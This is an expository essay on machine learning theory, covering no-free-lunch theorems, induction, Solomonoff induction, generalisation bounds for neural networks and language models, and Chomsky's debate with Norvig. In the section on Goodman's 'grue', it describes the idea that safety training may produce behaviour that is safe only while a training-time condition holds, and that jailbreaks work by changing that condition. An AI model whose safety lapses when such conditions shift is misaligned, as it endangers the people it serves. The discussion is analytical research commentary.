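f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

The product is zero at all three points. Multiplying out the rule on the 19-hour clock gives x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, so f(0) = 9.

Counting the rules in a class does not favor a linear rule over the cubic, because the cubic belongs to small classes as well as large ones. There are 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less, and 19 of them fit the three points, one for each possible value of f(0). But the cubic also belongs to the class of rules of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. That class has 361 rules, as does the class of rules of the form ax + b, and in each only one rule fits. A bound that depends on the number of rules gives both of these smaller classes the same guarantee.

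The guarantee requires a learner to choose a class in advance, but the theory gives no reason not to choose the second one. That class looks like cheating because its inventors chose it after seeing the points, but a learner could have chosen it before. If the true function is f(x) = x, a learner with the first class will do well and a learner with the second badly, and if it is the cubic, the reverse will happen. A general policy of preferring low-degree polynomials doesn't help much either, because they fit some simple rules badly, such as "round down to the nearest ten."

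### Hume's problem, and Goodman's

In the eighteenth century the philosopher David Hume asked what justifies people in expecting the future to resemble the past. Logic can't justify it, because there is no contradiction in the sun failing to rise tomorrow. Past experience can't either, because using it as evidence about the future already assumes that the future will resemble the past. Sterkenburg and Grünwald see the no-free-lunch theorems as versions of Hume's point about logic, since the theorems show that mathematics alone can't prove that a learner will do well.

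Nelson Goodman added in 1954 that even someone who knew that past patterns would continue wouldn't know which ones. He defined "grue" to mean, roughly, green if examined before some future date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Ebtekar and colleagues apply this to AI safety. Suppose a developer trains a system to give responses that are safe. They are also "saferous", meaning safe as long as some condition that held throughout training still holds, and dangerous otherwise. The developer can't tell from the training data which of the two the system has learned. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that most *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training, work by changing such a condition.

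Experience and evolution can't by themselves explain where good starting assumptions come from, because the counting argument also applies to a series of learning problems. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures in which every function on the 19-hour clock is equally common. Each day the creatures are tested on one number, and only those that return the same number survive. After tests on 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors are right about those three numbers. On the fourth day the number is new, and only one in 19 survives, as on the first day. Evolution therefore can't make an evenly mixed starting population any better at numbers it hasn't been tested on. Ebtekar and colleagues think the real starting population was uneven, because molecules form simple mechanisms more often than complicated ones.

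### What the theorems leave standing

Wolpert's average gives every possible world the same weight. Critics replied that this amounts to assuming learning is impossible, since under equal weights the messages already seen carry no information about the rest. Wolpert answered that anyone who prefers other weights has to justify them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think he has the burden of proof backwards, because he hasn't justified equal weights either and because it is unclear what it would mean for the universe to draw learning problems at random.

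A weaker claim, which does not rely on an average, is that for any method that draws conclusions from data alone, there is a situation in which it fails and another method succeeds. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, proves results of this kind about predicting an endless sequence of zeros and ones. The sequences that a given method eventually predicts without mistakes can be put in a numbered list, but those on which it fails are too numerous to list this way. Belot quotes the philosopher Hilary Putnam's conclusion that "there cannot exist a cleverest learning machine", since for any machine there is another that can learn all the same patterns and one more.

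Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that none of this undoes the guarantees of learning theory. Many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a *model*, which is their term for a set of rules or assumptions the user supplies. The guarantees are relative to that model. Suppose an engineer trains 100 candidate filters on half of 10,000 labelled messages and keeps the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the other half. By the formula they give, its expected error is at most about two percentage points above that of the best candidate. An engineer who keeps the filter with the most mistakes will end up close to the worst candidate. This doesn't contradict Wolpert's average, because when the labels of unseen messages are coin tosses, the best and worst candidates are equally bad.

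Sterkenburg and Grünwald also take up a criticism of Hume by the philosopher Elliott Sober. Every inference from experience needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one, such as the uniformity of nature. Someone who builds a spam filter relies on beliefs about email, and people can examine those beliefs without first settling whether nature is uniform. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that this doesn't answer Hume completely, because the beliefs about email need support too, and so does whatever supports them. They also admit that in large neural networks it is hard to separate the method from the model.

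Their reply works well for spam filters but is less satisfying for a chatbot, whose developers can't know in advance what people will ask and so have no short list of local beliefs to defend.

### Is simplicity a reason?

The traditional answer is *Occam's razor*, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos objected that for every area in which a simpler rule is more accurate, there is another in which it is less accurate. Sterkenburg accepts this about single rules, whose simplicity depends on the language used to describe them, but he defends a version of the razor for hypothesis classes. A lower VC dimension gives a stronger guarantee, which is a reason to express what one already knows as a simple class. But this version gives no reason to prefer either of the two classes of 361 rules on the 19-hour clock, because they are equally small.

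The philosopher Karl Popper equated simplicity with *falsifiability*, or how easily observations could refute a theory, and thought that theories with fewer adjustable numbers were more falsifiable. VC dimension looks like a more exact version of this idea. Suppose the claim is that a straight line separates spam from harmless messages, with each message plotted as a point. If three points form a triangle, no way of labeling them could refute the claim, but for any four points some labels would. According to Sterkenburg, David Corfield, Bernhard Schölkopf and Vladimir Vapnik argued in 2009 that VC dimension measures falsifiability better than Popper's count of adjustable numbers. Sine waves support their argument because they have one adjustable number but an infinite VC dimension.

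Corfield and his co-authors seem reluctant to call a low VC dimension "simplicity", and Vapnik once suggested that the theory should perhaps discard Occam's razor. Sterkenburg thinks a class that can fit almost any data can properly be called complex. This part of the dispute is mostly about terminology. A more substantial problem with equating VC dimension and falsifiability is that VC dimension depends on the sets of points that suit the class best. If a wave of the form sin(ax) is positive at x = 1 and x = 2 and negative at x = 3, it has to be negative at x = 4. Four observations can therefore refute the whole class, even though its VC dimension is infinite.

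### Betting on every program

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed including every rule that a computer can follow, instead of choosing a small class of rules. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) describe this method, *Solomonoff induction*, as combining Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the facts with Occam's preference for simple ones.

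The task is to predict the next bit of a sequence of zeros and ones. The method weights each possible computer program by the probability that random coin tosses would produce it. A particular ten-bit program has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, and each additional bit halves the probability. The method discards every program whose output doesn't match the sequence so far, and predicts the next bit by a weighted vote of the rest.

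Suppose the sequence so far is 010101. In an invented language, a 10-bit program prints "01" for ever, and a 16-bit program prints "010101" and then only ones. The shorter program has 64 times the weight of the longer one. If no other programs fitted, the method would predict a zero with probability 64/65, or about 98.5%. If the next bit were a one, the method would rule out the shorter program and base its predictions on the longer one.

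Theorists score such predictions with the *log loss*, which developers also use to train language models. If a predictor gave probability p to the bit that came up, its loss is log₂(1/p), so the loss is 1 bit at a probability of 50% and about 0.02 bits at 98.5%. If a rival predictor has weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰ in the mixture of all programs, the mixture gives any sequence at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the probability that the rival gives it. The mixture's total loss can therefore exceed the rival's by at most 100 bits, however long the sequence is. This bound holds without the i.i.d. assumption or any other assumption about where the data come from.

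This doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorems, because the mixture is compared only with predictors that a computer can run. On most possible sequences, no such predictor does much better than guessing, and neither does the mixture. The guarantee also depends on the log loss. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that if the method has to predict a definite zero or one each time, there is a sequence on which it gets every bit wrong, although one of the two constant predictions, "always zero" or "always one", would be right at least half the time.

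A larger drawback is that no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. Putnam's argument about learning machines shows why. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 50%. A computer can generate this sequence, so some program predicts it perfectly, while the predictor has a loss of at least one bit at every step. The gap between their total losses grows without limit, so the predictor can't have Solomonoff's guarantee.

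The method also depends on the programming language, because the length of a program does. A program in one language will run in another if an interpreter comes with it, so the two lengths differ by at most the length of the interpreter. But pure guessing takes 10,000 bits on a sequence of 10,000 bits, so if the interpreter is that long, the guarantee is worthless. Someone could also design a language in which the cubic on the 19-hour clock is a single symbol and f(x) = x takes several pages. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a result by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter that for any way of behaving in any environment, some choice of computer makes it optimal by Solomonoff's standard.

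Supporters such as Rathmanner and Hutter regard Solomonoff induction as a "gold standard" for practical methods to approximate. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) objects that any practical method counts as an approximation, given a suitable choice of computer and a limit on running time. Every approximation also loses the guarantee that made the ideal attractive. He thinks the remaining advice is hardly more than to consider as many hypotheses as possible, and he questions whether all the mathematics was needed to reach it.

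### Simple relative to what one already has

Ebtekar and colleagues agree that there is no absolute measure of simplicity. They propose measuring how easily a learner can obtain a rule, given the information it already has. Their example is the text of *Hamlet*. Someone with no other resources needs the whole play, someone with the right software needs only a compressed file, and someone with an internet connection needs one short command. For a reader who knows the play by heart, the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough.

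In the mathematical version, Solomonoff's computer can consult a store of background information, such as a copy of the web. The choice of programming language then matters much less, because a short program can fetch any interpreter the store contains. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that a rival can achieve substantially lower log loss only if its program contains information about the data that the store lacks. They also prove that a short program can't be expected to create such information. For example, a rival that already contained next year's sports results would predict them better, but programming skill alone can't produce that rival today.

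This gives a reason to prefer f(x) = x on the 19-hour clock. A short program can select it given only that f(4) = 4. For a program to select the cubic from that point alone, the programmer would have to put in about as much information as the other two points contain. The straight line could still be wrong, but Ebtekar and colleagues offer the assurance that no realistically available method would do much better. That is a weaker assurance than Hume wanted, but it may be the strongest anyone can have.

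They also say there is evidence that frontier AI systems "roughly approximate" this ideal, though they call it preliminary and leave open whether networks favour short programs in general. They cite a proof that a wide neural network with random weights is disproportionately likely to compute something that a much narrower one could also compute. They also cite experiments in which researchers trained a network on the output of random programs so that it would imitate Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg discusses a similar finding, that networks with random weights tend to compute functions that a common compression method can describe briefly. He thinks this identifies one particular bias, and that calling it a stand-in for universal simplicity adds nothing. His reading is safer on the present evidence, since a preference for functions that one compression method can describe briefly is much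 narrower than a preference for short programs.

Ebtekar and colleagues name Sterkenburg, Simon McGregor, Daniel Herrmann and Sven Neth among the critics of the gold standard. Herrmann showed that the usual learning guarantees hold equally well for an "anti-Occam" method, which chooses from small classes of complicated rules. Neth argues that supporters can't rely on two of their answers at once. The first is that computable approximations get around the fact that the ideal can't be computed. The second is that the choice of language stops mattering in the long run because different versions come to agree. The two answers conflict because two computable approximations may never agree.

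The store of background information helps with the choice of language, but it doesn't make the ideal computable. Ebtekar and colleagues remark that with unlimited computation "perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer", the network design behind today's language models. The ideal leaves out a large part of what engineers, and presumably intelligent machines, have to do, which is to find a good rule without trying every program.

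### Where the hand-written knowledge went

McCarthy wanted people to give a machine its knowledge as sentences. Developers of learned systems write far fewer sentences, but they still make assumptions when they choose a network's architecture, its training data and the error it should minimise. Built-in assumptions about the subject matter have weakened over time. Ebtekar and colleagues note that since Sutton's essay on the bitter lesson, even convolutional networks have largely given way to designs with less built-in structure. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that some assumptions must remain. Sterkenburg quotes Domingos's description of learning as a "knowledge lever", which turns a little knowledge into a lot.

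Most of what a language model learns about everyday things like eggs or cupboards comes from text that people wrote for one another. People still supply the knowledge, but they no longer have to notice each fact and write it in logic, the work that overwhelmed the knowledge engineers and the Cyc project. This is a large practical gain, not just a change in where the knowledge comes from.

A statistical learner's starting assumptions are harder to find than those of a symbolic program. Anyone could read McCarthy's premise that a county is drivable and dispute it. Sterkenburg observes that deep-learning engineers work largely by trial and error, using architectures and settings whose biases they poorly understand. An image classifier, for example, may tell water birds from land birds by whether the background contains water. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that this might be a fault in the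 algorithm or the best conclusion the training photographs support. In the second case, a better algorithm won't help, and someone who knows that ducks also walk on grass has to add photographs of them there.

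## Does the theory explain why large neural networks generalise?

Statistical learning theory warns against letting a program choose from too many rules, and large neural networks seem to ignore the warning. Many have far more weights than training examples, and their VC dimension is typically at least as large as the number of weights, yet they do well on examples they have never seen. Theorists could hope that something about the networks' design kept the number of usable rules small. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested that hope with a very simple experiment. (This Bengio is Samy, the brother of Yoshua.)

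### Learning labels that mean nothing

The experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as frogs, ships and trucks, with 50,000 for training. Zhang and colleagues replaced every training label with one drawn at random, so that one frog might count as a ship and the next as a truck. They then trained several standard networks on these labels without changing any of the training settings:

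| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Plain three-layer network | 1.74 million | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |

All three networks memorised essentially every random label, and training took only a small factor longer. They did no better than chance on new photographs because the labels had no relation to the images. The networks could also memorise labels for images of pure noise. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger network memorised 95.2% of the random labels.

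This means that bounds that depend only on how rich the hypothesis class is cannot explain why the network generalises. The penalty in such a bound has to be large enough for every source of data, including one with random labels. On that source the small Inception network had a training error of zero and a true error of about 90%, so the penalty must be at least 90 percentage points. The penalty is the same when the labels are correct, because the network and the number of examples are the same. The best guarantee the bound can then give is that the network will get no more than 90% of new photographs wrong, which is no better than random guessing. In fact it got 14% wrong. Theorists call a bound this loose *vacuous*.

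One possible reply was that engineers use *regularisation*, which discourages a network from fitting every detail, for example by penalising large weights. The figures in the table come from networks trained without it. Adding it raised the small Inception network's test accuracy only from 85.8% to 89.1%. It helped more on ImageNet, raising accuracy from 59.8% to 77.8%, but even 59.8% is far above the 0.1% that guessing would give. Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found "a precise formal measure under which these enormous models are simple".

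The experiment is also relevant to the old complaint that training a neural network is not a convex problem. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that training drives the error on the training data to zero even when the labels are random, so we may learn nothing about generalisation from a proof that training reaches the lowest possible error.

### Counting only the rules that training finds

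A network that can represent a bad rule will not necessarily learn it, so after 2016 many theorists tried to count only the rules that training reaches on real data. For instance, they measured how far the weights move from their starting values and proved bounds that depend on this distance instead of the number of weights.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested how generalisation bounds change as the training set grows. They trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits. With ten times as much data, test error fell to a little over a third of what it had been, but two leading bounds became almost five times larger because the weights moved further during training. The problem was less severe with larger training batches. Still, a bound that grows as test error falls can hardly explain why the network generalises.

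They then constructed an example in which every bound of this type must fail. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, a small signal that agrees with the label, and a very long list of random numbers unrelated to the label. The learner is a weighted sum, like the spam filter. Training multiplies each example by its label and adds the results to the weights, so the weights end up containing both the signal and the random numbers from every training example.

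With the sizes that Nagarajan and Kolter chose, the signal moves the score of any example 4 points in the right direction. On a training example, the copy of its random numbers stored in the weights adds about 32 more. On a new example, the random numbers match nothing in the weights and contribute little, so the score stays around 4 and the learner is nearly always correct. If we reverse the sign of every random number in the training set, the signal still contributes 4 but the random numbers contribute about −32. The total is then about −28, so the learner gets every one of these examples wrong.

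The reversed training set was exactly as likely to occur as the real one. *Uniform convergence*, the method behind the VC bounds and most of their successors, therefore fails here. It requires that, on nearly every possible sample, all the rules the learner might choose have a training error close to their true error. In this example, each rule has a true error near zero but an error of 100% on some ordinary sample. A theorist may exclude a few unlucky samples, but they must be the same ones for every rule, and each rule has its own bad sample. The bound is therefore nearly 100%, even if every rule in the hypothesis class has a true error near zero.

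Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a real network with 100,000 hidden units, which they trained to tell points on a sphere from points on a slightly larger sphere in 1,000 dimensions. Its test error fell steadily with more data. But when they moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified every moved point. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that training finds a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has tiny kinks around the training points. New points almost never land in the kinks, but a proof by uniform convergence has to account for them.

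All of this is consistent with the theorem that a class is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. That theorem is about learning every rule in a class from every possible source of data. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that uniform convergence can be necessary for this kind of learning and still not explain why a particular algorithm does well on a particular source.

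### Double descent

Another observation, called *double descent*, seemed to contradict the textbooks more directly. In many experiments, as a model grows, its error on new data falls, rises to a peak at about the size where the model can only just fit all the training data, and then falls again. According to the traditional account, the error should fall and then keep rising, because a model that is too small misses real patterns and one that is too large starts fitting accidents in the data. According to one standard textbook, a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly".

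A small invented example shows how extra weights can help. A model has one weight and one training example, whose feature is 0.1 and whose correct answer, 0, has been wrongly recorded as 1. The only weight that fits is 10, so the model predicts 20 for a new example with a feature of 2. If the model has three more features, each equal to 1 in the training example, many combinations of weights fit. Training that starts from zero finds the one with the smallest weights, about 0.03 for the old feature and 0.33 for each new one. For a new example with the features 2, 1, −1 and 1, the model then predicts about 0.4. The larger model still fits the mistake perfectly, but the mistake does far less harm because it is spread over four weights.

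Small weights only partly explain generalisation, even in models this simple. Zhang and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to handwritten digits and got a test error of 1.2%. When they first processed the images with a standard filter, the error halved, although the weights became much larger by the same measure.

### Paying by the bit

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that none of this required new theory. Double descent appeared in work on simple models as early as 1989, thirty years before it became well known. Other methods can also memorise random labels and still generalise well when trained on real ones. Wilson's example is a polynomial with terms up to the 150th power, trained with a heavier penalty on higher powers. The fitted curve is a straight line when the data lie on one, but it bends through every point when the data are pure noise.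 The polynomial can represent almost any curve, but training favours simple curves when they fit. Wilson calls such a preference a *soft inductive bias*, in contrast to a fixed limit on what a model can represent.

The theory that covers these cases is a small change to the argument about counting bad rules. That argument divided the permitted chance of failure, δ, equally among all the rules in the class. We can instead give some rules larger shares, as long as we fix the shares before seeing the data and they add up to no more than one. If a rule h has the share P(h), and n is the number of examples, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, for every rule at once,

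true error ≤ training error + √[ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ]

The size of the class no longer appears in the formula. A natural choice is to halve a rule's share for every extra bit needed to store it, as in Solomonoff induction. For a network that compresses to C bits, ln(1/P(h)) is then about 0.693 × C.

Suppose a network compresses to 1 million bits and is trained on 10 million examples, with δ at 5%. The numerator is about 693,000 and the denominator is 20 million, so the penalty is the square root of 0.035, or about 0.19. The true error is then at most 19 percentage points above the training error. If we store the same network as 10 million 32-bit numbers, it takes 320 million bits and the penalty is 3.3. An error rate can't exceed 1, so that bound is vacuous. To reduce the penalty to 5 percentage points, the network would have to fit into about 72,000 bits, or nine kilobytes.

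This bound can distinguish random labels from real ones. A random label from ten categories contains about 3.3 bits, so a network that reproduces 50,000 of them will almost certainly need at least 166,000 bits, however well it is compressed. With 50,000 examples, that makes the penalty at least 1.07, and the bound is vacuous, as it should be. Real labels follow patterns, so a network that fits them may compress to a much smaller file. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% on the true error of a network with millions of weights on CIFAR-10. This seems a good answer to the challenge from Zhang and colleagues, because it gives a formal sense in which an enormous network can be simple.

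### Which networks the bounds describe

Researchers have usually had to change the network to get useful bounds. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) used a related method from the 1990s called *PAC-Bayes*, in which the bound depends on how much information it takes to specify a whole range of weight settings instead of a single one. If a weight can lie anywhere between 0.3 and 0.5 without spoiling the network's answers, its later decimal places don't need to be specified.

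They trained six networks, with between 326,000 and 2.4 million weights, to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, using 55,000 images. Then they searched for a wide cloud of weight settings around each trained network that still gave good answers, and bounded the true error of a network that draws its weights afresh from the cloud for each image. The bounds were between 16% and 22%. For a network trained on random labels, the bound was vacuous. On test images, the networks with redrawn weights were wrong a little over 3% of the time, and the original networks less than 2%. So the theory proved that the networks had learned something, but it left most of their accuracy unexplained.

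Language models are trained to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) used the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model whose smallest version has 124 million weights. During training they adjusted only a much smaller set of numbers, from which a fixed formula computed the changes to the weights. They proved that this restricted model's most likely token would be wrong at most 96.4% of the time, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. The bound for GPT-2 trained normally was vacuous. The restricted model was much worse than the normal one and often wrote ungrammatical text.

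These bounds treated each document as one example. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) counted every token instead, which gave them up to 1.2 trillion examples. Tokens in a document aren't independent, so the researchers used a theorem that requires only that the model predict each token from the ones before it. With so much data, they no longer had to train the model specially. They used Meta's LLaMA 2 models, with the weights rounded to about two bits each. These models write good text, and the researchers proved an error of at most 47.5% for the version with 7 billion weights.

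With the larger sample, the bound covers only passages that are already in the dataset. It limits the model's average error on new next tokens, drawn for each of those passages from the process that produced the text. Lotfi and colleagues argue that most passages can continue in many ways, so a model can't do well on the new tokens by memory alone. They also estimated this average error for GPT-2 models of several sizes and found that it closely tracked the models' accuracy on other tasks.

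They also compared GPT-2 with word-counting models. Random guessing gives a log loss of 15.6 bits per token. The bound was 7.6 bits for GPT-2 with its full context and 15.3 bits for a model that predicts each token from the two before it, as IBM's trigrams did with words. The second bound is barely better than guessing because the model's table of counts takes up so much space. By this measure, GPT-2 is a much more compact description of English than a table of trigrams.

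Wilson, a co-author of both works on language models, says recent bounds become tighter as models grow, but the evidence is mixed. In the earlier work, the bound improved very slightly with size, from 12.12 bits for the smallest model to between 11.95 and 12.10 for the larger ones. With the LLaMA 2 models, the bound on error got worse, rising from 47.5% with 7 billion weights to 58.3% with 70 billion. The larger model fitted the data better, but not by enough to make up for its larger file.

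The tightest of these results is for the training that follows text prediction. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a language model tries to solve problems, a program checks its answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) applied this method to Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The researchers first trained a "teacher" version in a standard way. They then trained a "student" copy of the original model to imitate the teacher, but allowed it to change only in ways that take very few bits to describe. The student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy, and its guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of its measured accuracy.

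The guarantee is this tight because the bound's penalty depends only on the change to the model. The penalty that Zhu and colleagues report for mathematics implies, by the formula they use, that this change fits into less than a kilobyte. The original model's 4 billion weights add nothing to the penalty because they were fixed before this stage of training began. The bound therefore shows that the student didn't merely memorise its practice problems. It doesn't explain how the original model became so good that less than a kilobyte of changes could improve it so much. It also doesn't cover the teacher, or problems from a different source.

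### Is a valid bound an explanation?

Testing a network on new data is enough to estimate its error rate. With 10,000 test images, Dziugaite and Roy could bound the error of their original networks to within half a percentage point of the measured figure, while their theoretical bounds were more than ten points too high. A bound that uses only the training data is worth having mainly because it might explain why the network does well.

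When the bound applies to an altered network, that reason is weaker. In Nagarajan and Kolter's artificial example, deleting the stored random numbers from the weights would leave a very simple rule with an excellent bound. But they point out that this wouldn't fully explain why the original learner does well, and that no bound of this kind can be extended to the original. They suspect that the successful bounds for neural networks may work the same way, with the compression removing the kinks that training left behind. Wilson answers that compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals. That is fair for the rounded LLaMA 2 models, but much less so for the restricted GPT-2, whose log loss on new text was 10.5 bits per token, against 4.4 for the normal version.

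Even a bound on the original network would not fully explain why it generalises. Like the guarantees that Herrmann examined, the theorem would still hold if the largest shares went to complicated rules, but its bounds for real networks would then be useless. The explanation therefore depends on networks trained on photographs and text being compressible, which the theorem doesn't establish. Engineers discover this after training, by checking the size of the compressed file.

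Wilson has a partial explanation. As a network grows, the weight settings that fit the data and generalise well may come to outnumber those that fit it but generalise badly, so that almost any search method will find a good one. In the experiments Wilson cites, researchers drew weights at random until they found a network that fitted the training data, and it generalised about as well as one trained normally. If that holds widely, networks generalise more because of their design and the regularity of the world than because of the training procedure. Wilson still calls it an open question why larger networks should tend towards simpler solutions.

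Wilson also lists things about neural networks that remain poorly understood. Networks learn for themselves which inputs to treat as similar. For example, a network that estimates the angle of a face can treat two different faces turned at the same angle as similar. It isn't clear why networks are unusually good at this for complicated data. Another puzzle is that the valleys that made LeCun's critics worry about non-convex functions seem to be connected, which nobody had expected. When researchers train the same network twice from different starting points, they can usually find a path between the two results along which the training error stays close to zero.

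### A physics of learning?

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) propose a different kind of theory in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They call it *learning mechanics* and expect it to resemble physics. A bound has to hold in the worst case and is usually uninformative about the typical one. They instead want equations that predict, at least in broad averages, what a typical network will do during training, much as physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. They think the conditions are unusually good because researchers can measure every weight at every step and repeat any experiment. In their view, nothing about the process is hidden, and the problem is hard because it is complex.

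Their evidence includes simplified networks for which mathematicians can solve the training process exactly, and networks of unlimited width, which are sometimes easier to analyse than real ones. Methods for finding good training settings on a small network and transferring them to a large one have already been useful in practice.

They also point to regularities that researchers found by experiment, the best known being *scaling laws*. A language model's log loss on new text falls along a smooth curve as developers increase the model's size, the amount of training text or the amount of computing. The loss typically approaches some minimum, and each tenfold increase reduces the remaining distance to it by about the same fraction. In an invented example, the minimum is 1.5 bits, and models with 1 million, 10 million and 100 million weights have losses of 2.5, 2.0 and 1.75 bits. The distance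 from the minimum halves each time, so a model with a billion weights should reach about 1.63 bits. A developer can fit such a curve to small, cheap models and use it to decide how to spend the budget for a large one.

Simon and colleagues list scaling laws alongside Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Boyle's law of gases. Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately, but Newton later explained them. Scaling laws likewise predict the average loss without explaining it, and a developer can't use them alone to work out which problems a model with a loss of 1.63 bits will be able to solve. Simon and colleagues consider predicting scaling laws from more basic principles an open problem. Wilson cites recent work in which compression bounds fit the known laws for language models, so the two kinds of theory may eventually be connected.

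They differ in emphasis, however. Learning mechanics is mainly about how a network changes during training. If networks found by guessing generalise as well as trained ones, the details of training can't be the main reason networks generalise. Those details could still determine what a network learns first, how fast it learns and which settings make training fail, which engineers also need to know.

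### What the theory contributed

Theory guided the design of support vector machines, but Simon and colleagues say it still plays "little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". Theory based on VC dimension can't be used to distinguish a large network that has learned from one that has memorised its training data.

Wilson is right that this was never the whole theory. The version with unequal shares gives a sound reason why a network that fits its data and compresses well will also do well on new data from the same source, and it applies to some models that people use. It doesn't explain why ordinary training produces such networks, which is probably the larger part of the puzzle. Most of the bounds also assume that the source of data doesn't change, but the data from a chatbot's users does change.

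## Does successful prediction explain intelligence?

Even a complete theory of why networks generalise might not explain the things they imitate, such as how people speak. The linguist Noam Chomsky raised this problem in May 2011, at MIT's 150th-anniversary symposium on minds and machines. He said that statistical work on language had introduced a notion of success new to science, one that "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data".

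Chomsky had made the same complaint the previous October, in a lecture passage that Liberman (2011) transcribes in *Straw men and Bee Science*. He said that scientists devise artificial experiments that strip away complications because they want to know why things happen. Physicists, he said, don't look for the laws of motion by statistically analysing videos of falling leaves, and nobody would study how bees communicate by filming swarms and predicting what the bees will do next. On this view, a program that predicted every leaf's next move would not explain gravity.

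### Norvig's reply

Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, spent about 14 years trying to make language programs work with logical rules before he switched to probability. In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, he agrees that engineering success isn't the goal of science, but counts it as evidence, though not proof, that a model has got something right.

How much evidence successful prediction provides about intelligence depends on the model. IBM's trigram model, which predicted each word from the previous two, helped a computer transcribe speech, but nobody thinks people choose their words that way. Chomsky had shown in 1957 that models of this kind can't cover all of English. The verb needs an "s" in "She never, ever, ever fiddles with the wiring" but not in "I never, ever, ever fiddle with the wiring". With enough repetitions of "ever", the subject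 is too far back for the model to take into account. Norvig accepts the argument but says it applies only to models that treat sentences as chains of words. A grammar that builds sentences as trees doesn't have this limit, and its rules can still have probabilities attached.

Later statistical models have weakened another of Chomsky's early arguments. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and the same words in reverse order are not, although no English speaker had encountered either sentence before. Chomsky thought probability couldn't capture the difference. But a model can give unseen sentences a small probability instead of zero, as IBM's did. Norvig trained a crude model of this kind on books published from 1800 to 1954, before Chomsky's example appeared in print, and it rated the grammatical version about 10,000 times more probable than the reversed one.

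Norvig also argues that language is too variable for neat rules to describe well. His simplest example is the spelling rule "I before E, except after C". In every 10,000 words of English text, about 177 contain "ie" and 46 contain "ei", so "I before E" alone is right 79% of the time. But "cie" (as in "science") is nearly three times as common as "cei", so adding "except after C" lowers the rule's accuracy to 75%. Grammatical rules have similar exceptions. Dictionaries list "quake" as a verb without an object, but "it quaked her bowels" occurs in real English. A strict grammar must either reject the sentence as a mistake or allow many bad ones, while a probabilistic grammar can give it a low probability.

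Norvig claims more generally that a simple and true model of language may not exist. Chomsky had proposed that a few switches account for the differences between languages. One switch determines whether speakers can leave out the pronoun, as in the Spanish "tengo hambre" ("I'm hungry"), or must keep it, as in English. But English speakers drop pronouns too, for instance when they answer a question with "Don't know".

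The two sides relied on different theorems in arguing about whether children could learn language from examples. In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that for some large families of languages, no learner can be sure of identifying the right one exactly from example sentences alone. Many linguists took this to mean that children must be born knowing most of grammar. Norvig replies that children don't have to meet Gold's standard of exact identification. In 1969 J. J. Horning proved that a learner can identify probabilistic grammars to within any small error. Valiant's "probably approximately correct" definition relaxed the standard for other kinds of learning in much the same way. Norvig still thinks people have some inborn ability to learn language, but says nobody knows whether it is specific to language.

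Norvig's argument is weakest on explanation. If each of n judges on the US Supreme Court shakes hands with every other judge, the number of handshakes is n(n − 1)/2. Because the court has nine seats, a table listing the answers for zero to nine judges is just as accurate. Norvig says the formula and the table express the same theory, and that we can prefer the formula only for other reasons, such as its usefulness if Congress adds a tenth judge. The formula would then give 45 handshakes, an answer missing from the table. But being able to answer new cases like this is most of what Chomsky wanted. Unlike the table, a language model handles sentences it has never seen, but its accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence can't show whether it contains anything like the formula.

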